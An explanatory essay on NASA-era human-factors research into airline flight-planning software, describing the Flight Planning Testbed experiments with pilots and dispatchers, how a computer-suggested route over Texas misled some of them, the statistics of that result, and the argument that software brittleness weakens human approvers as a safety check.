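# How Seeing a Machine's Plan First Affects Human Planners' Judgment

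## Planning with a computer that proposes the plan

A planning aid is software that proposes, completes or checks plans for a person who makes the final choice. Airline dispatchers use such software to route flights, and pilots use it to change routes in the air. Around 1990, Philip Smith of Ohio State University and his colleagues Chuck Layton and Elaine McCoy studied for NASA whether people judge a computer's plan as well when they see it before working out their own. They gave airline pilots flight-planning problems involving storms.

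### Planning a way around a storm

*Enroute Flight Planning* (Smith, Layton and McCoy, 1990) uses an example to show how planning divides into levels. A crew flying from San Francisco to Detroit learns of a line of thunderstorms across its path over the Plains States. The crew's main decision is whether to go north or south of the storm, but to judge either choice, it also has to settle the waypoints (the navigational points that a route connects), altitudes and power settings.

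A plan is a sequence of actions that somebody chooses before acting. Smith, McCoy and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, use an equivalent textbook definition of planning: "deciding on a course of action before acting". A flight route is a plan, and so is the list of steps an AI agent writes before starting a task. Crews rarely fly the original plan exactly. The weather changes, traffic holds them at the wrong altitude, or a passenger falls ill, so much of planning is repairing an existing plan.

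Everything the crew could do about the storm makes up a space of possible plans. Its starting state consists of the aircraft's position, speed, weight and fuel, the current and forecast weather, the condition of the airports within reach, and the paths of other aircraft. Smith and colleagues list four moves: changing altitude, speed, route or destination. The crew can apply a move to just one stretch of the flight. Some constraints on the plan are absolute, such as the runway length the aircraft needs to land. Others are flexible. For example, 33,000 feet is an altitude for eastbound flights over the United States, but a controller may let a westbound flight use it when there is no oncoming traffic.

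The number of possible flight plans is enormous. If a long flight has twenty segments and the crew can choose from only five altitudes on each, a single route allows 5²⁰ altitude profiles, about 95 trillion, nearly all of them impractical. Nobody plans by listing them all. One alternative is to settle the coarse question first and the details afterwards. ABSTRIPS, a planning program Sacerdoti described in 1974, made a complete plan from the crucial elements, refined it level by level, and returned to an earlier choice when a detail proved impossible. Crews in the simulator studies by Smith's group often planned more casually. They asked air traffic control to steer them around the storm, or asked what other pilots had done, and assumed the rest of the flight would work out.

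Generating a route and evaluating one are different tasks. To generate routes, the crew has to think of options such as going north, going south, climbing over the storm or landing somewhere else, and then turn each one into connected waypoints. This is hard because there are so many possibilities, and the typical failure is overlooking a good route. To evaluate a route, the crew checks how near it passes to the storm cells, how the winds will affect fuel, how rough the ride will be, and what happens if the storm does not move as forecast. The number of possible routes hardly matters at this stage. Evaluation is hard because safety, fuel, time and comfort conflict, and Smith and colleagues concede that it is not clear how human planners trade them off.

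The two jobs still depend on each other. A crew can't compare a northern route with a southern one until someone has worked out both, because even a fuel estimate requires waypoints and altitudes. A crew that checks only one route and finds it acceptable doesn't learn whether a better one exists. People stop at one option even without a computer. In the simulator studies behind the 1990 report, Smith and colleagues often saw crews find one satisfactory solution and consider no others. After Detroit closed, one crew settled on Toledo as its alternate while still far away, and never considered whether it would have enough fuel to go elsewhere if Toledo's weather also turned bad.

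### What an aid of about 1990 could do

The group's own aid, the Flight Planning Testbed, ran on a Macintosh with two colour screens. One showed a map with current and forecast weather and up to four alternative routes. The other showed a flight log laid out like a spreadsheet, with the arrival time, remaining fuel, altitude and turbulence for each segment. When a pilot changed the route on the map, the program recalculated the log.

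The testbed could also search for a route. The pilot set the most turbulence and the most precipitation that he would accept (all thirty pilots in the later study were men) and named a destination, and the program looked for the shortest route along the established airways that met those terms. Leaving altitude aside, one can write the problem like this, where a route r consists of legs e, each with a length d(e):

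minimise the sum of d(e) over all legs e in r, subject to turbulence(e) ≤ T and precipitation(e) ≤ P on every leg, with r ending at destination D.

If no route met the terms, the program reported that. Once it had a route, a separate calculation picked the altitudes and speeds that would burn the least fuel in the forecast winds.

Fuel affected only the choice of altitude and speed, not the choice of route, and the shortest route in miles can cost more to fly if it runs into a headwind. The limits T and P also strongly affect which route is chosen. A crew that demands a smooth ride may get a route to the south, while the same crew may get one to the north if it accepts light turbulence. Factors the formula leaves out, such as passengers' connections or the chance that the forecast is wrong, cannot affect the answer.

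### Four ways to divide the work

A crew and a program of this sort can share the job in several ways, which differ mainly in who makes the first proposal.

The person can plan while the machine fills in the details. For example, a pilot clicks on the waypoints of a northern route, and the computer supplies altitudes, speeds, fuel and arrival time. OPTIM, an earlier program from 1983, had a similar role. The user gave it a horizontal route, and it computed a near-optimal altitude profile. When the work is divided this way, a southern route appears on the screen only if the pilot thinks to draw one.

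The program can propose a route on request, once the pilot states the destination and the limits. Pilots already delegated in this way to people on the ground, with questions like "Can you find us a route north of this storm?" The pilot chooses when to ask, so he may have studied the weather and half decided to go north first, or he may ask straight away.

The machine can also propose a plan without being asked. In the most active version of the testbed, the program displayed an alternative as soon as it detected a problem with the original route, so the crew saw the problem and a proposed solution at the same time. By default, the alternative avoided all turbulence and precipitation and kept the original destination. Diverter, another system of the period, did the same for emergency changes of airport. It scored each option on factors such as safety, weather and fuel, and recommended the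 one with the highest total. Smith and colleagues objected that it did not let pilots add their own criteria.

A machine can also carry out its plan unless someone vetoes it. Smith's group did not test a version like that. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) describes a step toward it in the MD-11 airliner, which rearranged some of its own subsystems after certain hardware failures, leaving the crew less to do. *Alternative Architectures for Distributed Cooperative Problem-Solving in the National Airspace System* (Smith, Billings and colleagues, 1999) traces a similar change between people at the US Federal Aviation Administration. Under "management by permission", airlines cleared their preferred routes with the agency's traffic managers. Under the "management by exception" that followed, airlines chose their routes and the traffic managers stepped in only where necessary.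 Airlines gained from the change, but less than they might have, because asking permission had forced conversations in which dispatchers learned about congestion, and the new scheme did not replace them.

The practical difference between software that suggests a plan and software that carries it out is what happens when the person does nothing. If a crew ignores a suggested route, it stays on its old one, but if it ignores an automatic reroute, it flies the new one. More automation also changes what is left for the person to do. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) makes the general point that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". The crew over the Plains moves from generating routes towards evaluating ones it did not generate.

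### Why a person keeps the last word

A plan's approver is the person who must accept, change or reject it before anyone carries it out. Aviation had approvers long before it had planning software. When a crew asks to deviate around a storm, the controller checks the request against other traffic. The airline's dispatcher, who shares responsibility for the flight's safety with the crew, may notice that the new route leaves very little fuel for circling at the destination. Neither necessarily judges the whole plan, but one advantage of this arrangement is that each may catch what the others overlook.

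Designers kept a human approver over planning aids partly because they could not fully automate the task. Smith and colleagues considered full automation infeasible for the foreseeable future because there was no workable way to reason about uncertain events or weigh safety against cost and comfort. HAT Lab's *Contingency Management with Human Autonomy Teaming* (2018), a NASA presentation, again ruled out full automation "for the foreseeable future" for dispatchers, pilots and controllers.

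A more principled reason is that a designer cannot anticipate every situation, and a program that works well inside its model may produce a poor plan outside it. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, call the person "in the loop" the typical "safety valve" for this problem. Pilots seem to work as one much of the time. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*, Pritchett argues that accident statistics are misleading because they record the cases in which the crew could not overcome a technical failure and leave out the countless ones in which the crew did.

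Planning also involves preferences. Faced with an isolated storm, one experienced pilot will pass close by to save fuel and another will keep well clear. Nobody has an objective way to say which is right, so a program that makes the choice has to be built to follow somebody's preference.

All of this assumes that the person approving the plan actually evaluates it. In the 1990 report, Smith and colleagues already wondered whether pilots would understand what the computer was and was not considering, and whether those who did would notice when the program was operating outside the situations it was built for. They tentatively suggested keeping people active in the planning itself, which is harder when the software has already done the planning.

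### Two ways for the approver to be wrong

Over-reliance means accepting a machine's proposal when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. The San Francisco crew would be over-relying on the aid if they agreed to its route through a gap that is likely to close. They would be under-relying on it if they distrusted its sound northern route, drew their own to the south and spent the next hour in a headwind.

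In these definitions, a plan can be wrong because it is unsafe or because a clearly better one was available. It must also be wrong given what the crew could have known at the time, so a reasonable route does not count as wrong just because the storm later did something nobody could have predicted.

Under-reliance and over-reliance are seldom equally harmful. For a rerouted airliner, under-reliance usually means some extra fuel and a late arrival, while over-reliance may mean flying into a thunderstorm. Suspicion alone makes approvers reject more good plans as well as more bad ones, so it reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance. Reducing both requires approvers to get better at telling good plans from bad ones.

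The words "overreliant" and "overtrusting" describe an outcome without identifying its cause. A pilot who accepts a bad route counts as over-reliant whether he glanced at it or spent ten minutes honestly checking it. Smith and colleagues therefore call these labels rather shallow, because they reveal little about how a system's design affected the pilot's thinking. The cause can be hard to determine even after an accident. Billings discusses two accidents, involving a Northwest MD-82 at Detroit and a Delta 727 at Dallas, in which the crews apparently skipped a required check of the aircraft's configuration before takeoff and the automatic warning that should have caught the omission failed. He thinks the presence of a usually reliable warning may have changed how the crews behaved, but an accident report can't show what the same crews would have done without it. And if the crews were relying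 on anything, it was the warning's silence, not a plan.

Experiments can make that comparison, and in those that Smith's group ran, some pilots accepted a poor route that the computer had suggested. People who study planning aids explain such errors in three ways. The first is that the aid is at fault, because its proposals turn bad where its model of the world leaves something out, which is where the approver most needs help. The second is that seeing a plan first narrows what people look for and how they weigh what they find, either by pulling their judgment towards the plan or by replacing their own search. The third is that the person may not be at fault, because someone who sensibly follows an aid that is usually right, and cannot easily tell when it is wrong, will sometimes accept a bad plan.

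## The flight-planning experiments with pilots and dispatchers

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) reported the experiment in which pilots accepted the computer's poor route. The participants were 30 male volunteers from eight major airlines, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying and 1,800 hours in military aircraft. Each spent about half of a three-hour session learning to use the Flight Planning Testbed, then worked through four weather problems while thinking aloud. The testbed also recorded every action for later replay, a feature described in an earlier paper on the same experiment, *An empirical evaluation of computer-based tools to aid in enroute flight planning* (Layton, Smith and colleagues, 1992).

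The researchers assigned the pilots at random to three versions of the software, ten to each. The sketching group drew their own routes and left the details to the computer. The on-request group could also have the computer find a route within limits they set. The automatic group had both tools, and each problem opened with a suggested route, which the computer had found under its default limits of no turbulence and no precipitation. The experimenter told these pilots they could take the suggestion, keep the original route or develop their own.

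Only the automatic group always worked in machine-first order, seeing the machine's proposal before working out their own. Pilots in the on-request group could study the weather before asking for a proposal, or ask at once. All thirty participants faced the same four problems in the same order, and each had to decide what the aircraft should do. Nobody flew the plans, so the researchers judged each route by its fuel use, its flight time and how close it passed to the storms.

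For each problem, the researchers also counted the pilots who explored more than one class of solution in detail, for example routes both north and south of a storm. A pilot had explored a class in detail if he had put a route of that kind on the screen, whether he drew it or the computer did, but not if he had only talked about one.

### Two storms where the computer's route was sound

In the first problem, a solid line of thunderstorms lay across the path of a flight from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago. The storm tops reached 37,000 feet, the aircraft could climb no higher than 33,000, and the forecast showed the one gap in the line closing. All thirty pilots chose a route to the north. Nine of the ten pilots in the on-request group and nine of the ten in the automatic group chose exactly the route the computer proposed, but only two of the ten in the sketching group did.

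That difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because there are many ways to fly north of a storm and two people drawing by hand will seldom pick the same one. It matters more that six of the sketchers instead chose a route that stayed farther from the storm, while at most two of the other twenty pilots did so. If the software had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur less than once in a hundred experiments.

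Layton and colleagues traced the difference to a single decision over South Dakota. After the waypoint at Dupree, a pilot could continue east to Redwood Falls, Minnesota, or save fuel by starting to turn south towards Sioux Falls. Sketchers built their routes one leg at a time, so they had to zoom in around Dupree to choose the next leg, and the enlarged map showed that the line to Sioux Falls passed close to the forecast storm. Several sketchers then wondered aloud what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One talked about the system moving further north and new storms popping up.

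Most of the other pilots never faced that decision. They looked at the computer's finished route on a map of the whole country, saw that it cleared the storm, and checked the fuel and arrival time. One on-request pilot selected the route after noting that it was shorter than the original and left plenty of fuel. Only five of the ten pilots in the automatic group displayed the airways, compared with all ten sketchers. The groups hardly differed in their use of other displays, such as radar and fronts. These pilots had much the same weather information as the sketchers, but the task didn't prompt them to consider what would happen if the weather changed.

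In this case it did no harm. Layton and colleagues call the computer's route and the more cautious ones all reasonable. Their caution also led two of the sketchers to leave the original route later than they could have, which burned more fuel. The researchers came up with the explanation after seeing the results. Before the experiment they had predicted in general terms that pilots given a suggestion would think less about uncertainty in the forecast, but they had not noticed that the first problem would bring this out. They remark that they had made the same mistake as the pilots in the automatic group.

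The second problem ran from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, again with a solid line of storms in the way. The southern part of the storm looked smaller, which made a southern detour tempting, but there were headwinds to the south and tailwinds to the north. Four of the ten sketchers went south, and their routes burned about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Nine pilots in the on-request group and all ten in the automatic group went north, as the computer proposed. Layton and colleagues put the probability of such a difference by chance at 0.044.

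Three sketchers never opened the wind display. Pilots were generally uncomfortable with it, and several did not know how to read the wind's strength or direction from the charts. But looking at the wind does not fully explain the difference. Only three of the ten on-request pilots looked at it, yet nine of the ten got the better route because the computer gave it to them. The computer had not considered the wind either. Its search minimised distance, and the shortest acceptable route happened to have the tailwind.

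Exploring more routes doesn't fully account for it either. Eight sketchers drew both a northern and a southern route, more than in either other group, so at least two of the four who went south had a northern route on the screen to compare. The testbed showed the estimated fuel and arrival time for every route a pilot drew, so a pilot who never opened the wind map could still have seen the wind's effect in those numbers. The aid was useful here because it found a good route among a great many, and pilots searching on their own sometimes missed it.

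### A poor suggestion over Texas

Layton and colleagues designed the third problem as a brittle case, meaning a situation that a tool's model doesn't cover and for which the tool proposes a poor plan. They used real weather data from the National Center for Atmospheric Research. A flight had left Cheyenne, Wyoming, for San Antonio, Texas, two minutes earlier, and thunderstorms were scattered between the two cities.

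The storm tops ranged from 28,000 to 43,000 feet, and one of the tallest storms was directly on the planned route. The forecast showed the storms drifting north and slightly east. A pilot could go around them to the east or west, but both routes had problems.

With no turbulence or precipitation allowed, the computer proposed an eastern route that ran between two large, severe storms and passed extremely close to the forecast position of an intense one. Thunderstorms in Texas are volatile, and the two might have grown together with the aircraft between them. With light turbulence and light precipitation allowed, the computer proposed a western route, which Layton and colleagues considered clearly more reasonable. The automatic group saw the eastern route. The program had proposed it because it treated the storms' predicted positions as certain and so accepted a narrow gap between them.

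One member of the sketching group took the eastern route, as did three pilots in the on-request group and four in the automatic group. Before the experiment, the researchers had predicted that some of the automatic group would take it.

Nine of the ten automatic pilots explored more than one class of route in detail, compared with five sketchers and three on-request pilots. So at least three of the four automatic pilots who chose the suggested eastern route had also looked at an alternative. The comparison slightly overstates how much more the automatic group explored, because those pilots started with a suggested route on the screen and could cover two classes with one sketch, while a sketcher had to draw both.

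Pilot A9, from the automatic group, considered the better route but chose the worse one. He compared the suggested eastern route with the original before looking at the weather. Then he compared the two against the weather and sketched a western route by way of Amarillo and Roswell. He rejected the western route after the turbulence display showed moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet over its last third, and he took the eastern route. In the debriefing, he said he would prefer the western one.

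Several pilots in the automatic group went through much the same steps. They noted the suggested eastern route, produced a western one, found turbulence on it, dropped it, thought of no other plausible route, and went back to the suggestion. Layton and colleagues fault them for rejecting a plan on one criterion instead of comparing whole plans, and for then accepting the eastern route by default, without any sign that they had considered how the storms beside it might develop.

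The criterion they used also favoured the computer's route. The computer had searched only for routes that avoided turbulence, so its eastern route was bound to do well on a turbulence check, and better than the western one. The eastern route was dangerous because the forecast was uncertain, and no display in the testbed measured that. A pilot could see on the radar map how close the storms were, but he had to judge for himself how far to trust the forecast.

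C8, a pilot in the on-request group, asked for a route under the strictest limits and got the eastern one. After looking further at the weather, he sketched a western route and found moderate turbulence towards the end. A9 had discarded a route because of turbulence, but C8 raised the altitude on that stretch to get above it. He then compared two western routes at some length and chose one, adding that he might have to change it as the weather developed. But a sketcher who tried climbing on his own western route went back to the lower altitudes because of the fuel.

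Pilots could also choose a poor route without a suggestion from the computer. Pilot S6 was the one sketcher who chose the eastern route. At Pueblo, Colorado, he asked whether to go next to Tucumcari or Amarillo, and chose Amarillo because it was farther from a storm. At Amarillo he made a similar choice and picked Wichita Falls, which led him between the two severe storms. He never compared the whole eastern route with the whole western one. Layton and colleagues identify this as elimination by aspects, a strategy Amos Tversky described in 1972, in which people discard options one criterion at a time. S6 also seems to have misread the display. He planned an early leg from the forecast map, which showed storms just south of Pueblo, when the current map showed none there. Like A9, he said in the debriefing that the western route was clearly preferable. So a pilot's later regret is not enough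 to show that the computer's suggestion caused his choice.

The other nine sketchers avoided the gap, but not all of them planned well. Two made six attempts each before settling on a route. Another routed the flight around the eastern side of the storms, which was safe enough but used 24% more fuel than the reasonable western route. The counts of poor plans do not include his.

### A storm near Dallas with no right answer

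In the last problem, an isolated thunderstorm was near Dallas, on the way from Albuquerque to New Orleans. The shortest way around it was to the north, but the storm was moving slowly north-east, and pilots' rule of thumb is to pass a thunderstorm on the upwind side. A southern route used 368 pounds more fuel, about 2%, and took three minutes longer.

The computer suggested going north. Five pilots in the sketching group, five in the on-request group and seven in the automatic group went north. Ten pilots went south, and one in each group kept to the original path at a different altitude. The two extra pilots who went north in the automatic group may reflect a slight pull towards the suggestion, or no effect at all. Layton and colleagues found no strong evidence that the software affected the pilots' choices in this case, and they thought the smaller number of possible routes might be the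 reason.

Some pilots who saw the suggestion still thought about the forecast. The computer gave C8 the northern route twice, first under strict limits and then under looser ones. He talked through how uncertain the forecast was, where the aircraft was relative to the storm and what he would give up to avoid the risk altogether, then chose the southern route. A7, in the automatic group, drew his own southern route, compared it with the suggestion and took it. Seeing a suggestion evidently does not stop an experienced pilot from reasoning about uncertainty. The suggestion in the Texas problem may have been harder to resist because the alternative had a visible defect.

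### Four pilots against one

The table gives the counts that Layton and colleagues report, out of ten pilots in each group.

| Problem | Pilots who… | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland to Northbrook | took the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| | explored more than one class of route | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Oakland to Joliet | went north, the faster way | 6 | 9 | 10 |
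| | explored more than one class of route | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | took the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| | explored more than one class of route | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | went north | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| | explored more than one class of route | 6 | 5 | 9 |

In their NASA report on the same thirty pilots, Smith and colleagues wrote that one design caused "four times as many pilots" to accept a poor change of route. The phrase is accurate, but it compares four pilots with one.

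Fisher's exact test shows how much weight such a difference can bear. Suppose the software made no difference, and the same five of these twenty pilots would have taken the eastern route whichever version they used. The chance that exactly k of the five would then have landed in the automatic group is

C(10, k) × C(10, 5 − k) ÷ C(20, 5),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For k = 4 this is 2,100 ÷ 15,504, and for k = 5 it is 252 ÷ 15,504, which together make about 0.15. Counting the equally lopsided splits in the other direction doubles that to 0.30. A difference of this size would therefore appear in about three experiments out of ten even if the suggestion had no effect at all.

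Layton and colleagues report no statistical test on these counts. The chi-square test that gives their p-value of 0.044 for the second problem gives about 0.30 for the third. The experiment therefore provides stronger statistical evidence that the computer helped pilots find the northern route than that it harmed their planning over Texas, although flying between two severe storms is a far more serious outcome than a few minutes' delay.

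Ten pilots per group was too few to establish whether the groups differed. Since one sketcher made a poor choice, seven of the ten pilots in the automatic group would have had to choose poorly for Fisher's test to give a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. If the true rates were 10% and 40%, researchers would need roughly 30 to 40 pilots per group for a good chance of detecting the difference. The observed rate of four in ten in the automatic group is also imprecise, and is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

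In the on-request group, where pilots had to ask for a suggestion to get one, three took the eastern route, one fewer than in the automatic group. Across both groups, seven of twenty pilots took it, compared with one of the ten who couldn't get a route from the computer, but Fisher's test still gives a p-value of about 0.21. The two groups also differed in which routes they saw. An on-request pilot who allowed light turbulence got the western route, so he might never have seen the poor one. The design therefore can't separate the effect of seeing a proposal early from the effect of seeing that particular proposal.

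The fixed order of the problems is another difficulty. By the time pilots in the automatic group reached the Texas problem, the computer had given them two sound routes, and they had accepted nineteen of the twenty suggestions. They therefore had good reason to trust the third, which matters if it is sensible to follow a usually reliable aid. Had the Texas problem come first, fewer might have accepted the computer's suggestion, or more might have, since they would have had less practice with the sketching tool. There is no sign in the exploration counts that the automatic group was growing complacent, though. None of them explored a second class of route in the first problem, four did in the second, and nine did in each of the last two. This rise may be due only to the later problems offering more doubtful choices.

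The most serious limit is that there was only one brittle case. Testing more pilots would have given a better estimate of how often people accept this eastern route, but not of how often they accept poor routes in general. Several pilots rejected the western alternative because of turbulence. In another brittle case, the better plan might have no obvious flaws, or people might not think of an alternative.

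Unlike the counts, the recordings of what the pilots said and did show the order in which A9 looked at things. That order closely fits the researchers' account of how he and others fell back on the suggestion. The account is still a reconstruction, and the researchers knew which group each pilot belonged to when they explained his choice. A pilot who says nothing about the forecast may also have considered it silently. The pilots planned alone, with no copilot to question the route and no dispatcher or controller to check it.

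These results don't make the software a bad aid overall. Of the 120 plans the pilots chose, Layton and colleagues judged only the eight eastern routes unacceptable on safety grounds. The pilots liked the testbed, and one said approvingly that using it was "like delegating responsibility."

### The same experiment with dispatchers

Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan routes for a living, whereas pilots only occasionally change them in flight. They describe the experiment as otherwise identical. They asked when and how the computer's suggestions change dispatchers' planning, for better or worse, and how well dispatchers judge a situation that calls for a new route and find one. The report's abstract lists these questions but not the answers.

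Smith and colleagues used data from all 57 participants in their 1997 paper on brittleness. They conclude that a recommendation that arrives early in a person's own evaluation of a problem can significantly affect how that person assesses the situation and compares the alternatives. If the tool's brittleness leads to a poor recommendation, they say, it can strongly influence the person towards a poor decision.

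The abstract of the 1997 paper doesn't give counts by design for either profession, so it has no rate to compare with the pilots' four in ten. If the dispatchers had split evenly, nine to a design, and behaved like the pilots, about four of the nine in the automatic group and one of the nine sketchers would have taken the eastern route. The pooled figures would then be eight out of nineteen against two out of nineteen, and Fisher's test would give a p-value of about 0.06. The evidence would be stronger if the dispatchers followed the suggestion more often than the pilots did, and weaker if less often.

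The pilots' results also don't fully support the abstract's emphasis on timing. Pilots who could ask for a route whenever they liked did almost as badly as those who saw one at the outset. Unless the difference was larger among the dispatchers, the experiments show that a poor proposal can mislead people, but not how much it matters that the proposal comes early.

Repeating the experiment with dispatchers makes it less likely that the result was due to something peculiar to pilots, such as how they are trained to think about weather. But the experiment was identical, so the dispatchers faced the same four problems, and the Texas storm was again the only one for which the computer made a poor suggestion.

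## The view that planning aids fail where their model of the world ends

The computer's route over Texas was poor because the program treated the forecast as certain, a limitation its designers knew about in advance. Smith and colleagues describe this as a case of brittleness, a tool's tendency to fail in situations its designers did not foresee or model. In their view, the person who should catch the tool's bad plans is badly placed to do so, because the tool's proposal has already affected how that person sees the problem.

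The view belongs to cognitive systems engineering, the study of people and machines as one working system. Researchers in this field ask how well a crew and its software plan together, and which features of the software and the task explain the result. Smith, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Making Brittle Technologies Useful*, use the term "competence envelope" for the range of situations a technology can handle. They ask how a system's design affects people's performance in situations outside that range.

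### Four ways a tool becomes brittle

One of the four causes of brittleness that Smith and colleagues list in their 1997 paper is that designers cannot anticipate every situation in which people will use a tool. The route search in the Flight Planning Testbed worked with turbulence, precipitation and a destination. If volcanic ash drifted across the airway, a program of this kind could draw the shortest route through it, because ash is neither turbulence nor precipitation. Ash can stop a jet engine, but the program would give no warning, since the route would meet every limit it checks.

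Designers also simplify on purpose, to save money or time or because the technology allows nothing better. The testbed treated the forecast as certain, and it had other simplifications of this sort. Pilots could sketch a route only by joining established navigational points, although real crews can ask controllers for a direct course between two places. The weather displays showed only current conditions and a forecast for one hour ahead, although the routes in one sample flight log took about four hours to fly. These choices are reasonable for a research prototype, but a pilot who sees only a coloured line on a map may not know about them.

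A little arithmetic shows why the forecast mattered so much. Let m be the predicted distance between a route and the edge of a storm at the moment the aircraft passes. The program accepted any route that the forecast showed as clear, in effect any m above zero. Now suppose the error in the storm's predicted position follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ. The chance that the storm actually reaches the route is then

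1 − Φ(m/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 15 miles (a figure chosen only for illustration), a route with 5 miles of predicted clearance has a 37% chance of meeting the storm, and a route with 40 miles has a chance of about 0.4%. For a gap with a storm 5 miles away on each side, and independent errors, the chance that at least one storm reaches the route is about 60%.

The program treated all these routes as equally acceptable and then picked the shortest. The shortest way around an obstacle runs along its edge, so the program favoured the routes where a small forecast error would matter most. An optimiser with a simplified model therefore does worse than a planner who picks at random among the acceptable routes, at least on the factor the model leaves out.

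A designer who knows every rule in a program can still misjudge what the rules will produce. Over Texas, the testbed's default limits of no turbulence and no precipitation ruled out the safer western route because of some rough air, although such strict limits look cautious.

Layton and colleagues foresaw that result. Their own oversight in the first problem was slightly different, since it concerned the pilots and the program together rather than the program alone. They concluded that general predictions about a design are not enough, and that designers should work through particular scenarios, predict in detail what users might think and do in each, and then test the design on real users, because even detailed predictions will miss things.

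The last cause is faulty implementation, when the program does not do what its designers intended. If a programmer reversed the sign of the wind, headwinds would seem to save fuel, and the slower southern route from Oakland to Joliet would seem to use less fuel. Checking the program against its specification can expose this error, but it would not expose the Texas simplification, because there the program followed its specification.

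### Designers simplify as their users do

A designer's blind spots may also resemble the user's. Feltovich, Hoffman and colleagues (2004) argue in *Keeping it too simple* that people who design systems for complex work face the same difficulties as the people who do the work. They describe a "reductive tendency", meaning that anyone's understanding of a complicated field is always incomplete and somewhat too simple. Designers show it when they assume that a design principle will work the same way across many different and changing settings. David Woods, a co-author, also sat on the committee for Layton's dissertation, from which the pilot study came.

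Feltovich and colleagues note that software could help most with the features of a task that people find hard. If designers also find those features hard, the software may be weakest where its users are weak. The pilot study fits this pattern. The program did not account for forecast uncertainty, some pilots apparently didn't consider it, and the researchers left it out of their own predictions for the first problem. One experiment can't show how often such overlaps occur, but they would weaken any arrangement that relies on a person to make up for the software's gaps, because it works best when the person and the software make different mistakes.

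### The safety-valve argument

The argument that Smith and colleagues build on brittleness has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every planning aid works from a model that leaves something out, so some of its proposals will be poor.
2. Designers keep a person in charge of the final decision in order to catch the poor proposals.
3. Seeing a proposal changes how that person assesses the situation and compares the alternatives.
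4. The person is therefore a weaker check than the designers assumed, and the weakness does its damage when the proposal is poor.

The first premise, that a program contains a finite description of a world that can always produce something new, is largely conceptual. It holds for weather, air traffic and passengers, but not for chess, because a program can contain the complete rules of chess and nothing outside them can affect the game. How often an omission leads to a bad plan, and how bad the plan is, are separate empirical questions. An aid that proposes a slightly wasteful route once in ten thousand flights is also brittle, but its brittleness would be little cause for worry.

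The second premise describes how designers work, and they have a good reason to work this way. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) concludes that controllers can clearly outdo automation at problems that call for creativity or for knowledge from distant fields. The report adds that controllers need accurate information in a lasting form to do this, for example on a screen and not just over the radio, so the case for keeping a person depends on the information that person has.

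People who oversee automation often lack such a footing. According to *Human Automation Teaming*, a paper on how people and automation might share goals, designers have added human overseers to brittle or incomplete systems, and these overseers are usually "out of the loop" when the automation hands them a problem it can't handle. A planning aid can leave its user worse off, because it may not hand over the problems it can't handle. The testbed presented its poor Texas route the same way it presented its sound ones.

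The argument depends on the third premise, which is empirical. Layton and colleagues chose the Texas weather to test whether a suggestion would draw pilots into the computer's "world", so that they failed to use what they knew about unreliable forecasts. The pilots' choices over Texas suggest that it did but don't establish it, and the first problem gives stronger evidence. The brittleness view is compatible with whichever psychological explanation of this effect turns out to be right.

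If the three premises hold, the conclusion follows from an argument about independent errors. Suppose that an aid makes a dangerous proposal on one flight in a hundred, and that pilots planning alone would choose an equally dangerous route in a tenth of those cases. If seeing the proposal had no effect on the pilots, a dangerous plan would go ahead on one flight in a thousand. If seeing it raised their error rate to 40%, a dangerous plan would go ahead on one flight in 250. That is four times as often, but still less often than the one flight in a hundred expected if the software flew its own plans without a pilot's approval.

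Smith and colleagues' conclusion could mean that a proposal influences people about equally in all cases but does no harm when the proposal is good, as in the first problem. It could also mean that a proposal influences people more in brittle cases than in ordinary ones, but nothing in the flight-planning data supports this stronger reading.

The argument needs only the weaker reading, but that reading makes it hard to tell whether approvers are doing their job. As long as the aid stays within its competence, an approver who checks every plan carefully and one who barely looks will approve the same good plans, so their records will look identical.

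In *AI Safety and Automation Bias: The Downside of Human-in-the-Loop*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) raise the same worry about AI systems in general. They argue that over-relying on an automated system erodes the user's ability to control it meaningfully. Their definition of automation bias includes favouring a system's output "even in the face of contradictory information". The problem can be harder when a planning aid is brittle, because the person approving its plan may see little contradictory information. Over Texas, for example, the turbulence display favoured the computer's route.

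### Keeping the person busy

One response to brittleness is to give the person more of the work, on the reasoning that someone who has to build the plan will stay involved and notice when a situation is unusual. Layton and colleagues call the extreme form of this argument a "straw man" because people make errors too, as one sketcher did over Texas. They therefore reject "avoid excessive automation" as a general rule and ask designers to weigh both users' errors and their own. Designers' errors are harder to weigh because they include failures in situations nobody has thought of.

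The same trade-off appears outside aviation. Researchers were studying how people work with expert systems, programs that apply rules obtained from specialists, before the flight-planning experiments. Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) studied technicians in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*. In *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1996) studied hospital laboratories, where technologists identify the antibodies in a patient's blood. They collected data on the technologists' errors and compared expert system designs for reducing them. A laboratory that stopped using its brittle software would still have to deal with those errors.

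### If the tool models the uncertainty

An obvious objection to the brittleness view is that the Texas failure was easy to prevent. A better program would treat the forecast as a range of possible outcomes. Instead of requiring a route to clear the storm on the forecast map, it could require that

1 − Φ(m/σ) ≤ 0.05,

which means that the chance of meeting the storm may not exceed 5%. With σ at 15 miles, the program would then keep about 25 miles away from each storm's predicted edge. It would have rejected a route that passed extremely close to one.

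The objection succeeds against the example of the Texas route. Planning software doesn't have to ignore uncertainty, so a defect in one prototype from about 1990 doesn't prove that such software must fail. The objection also weakens the general argument, because each improvement to the model leaves fewer situations in which the aid goes wrong.

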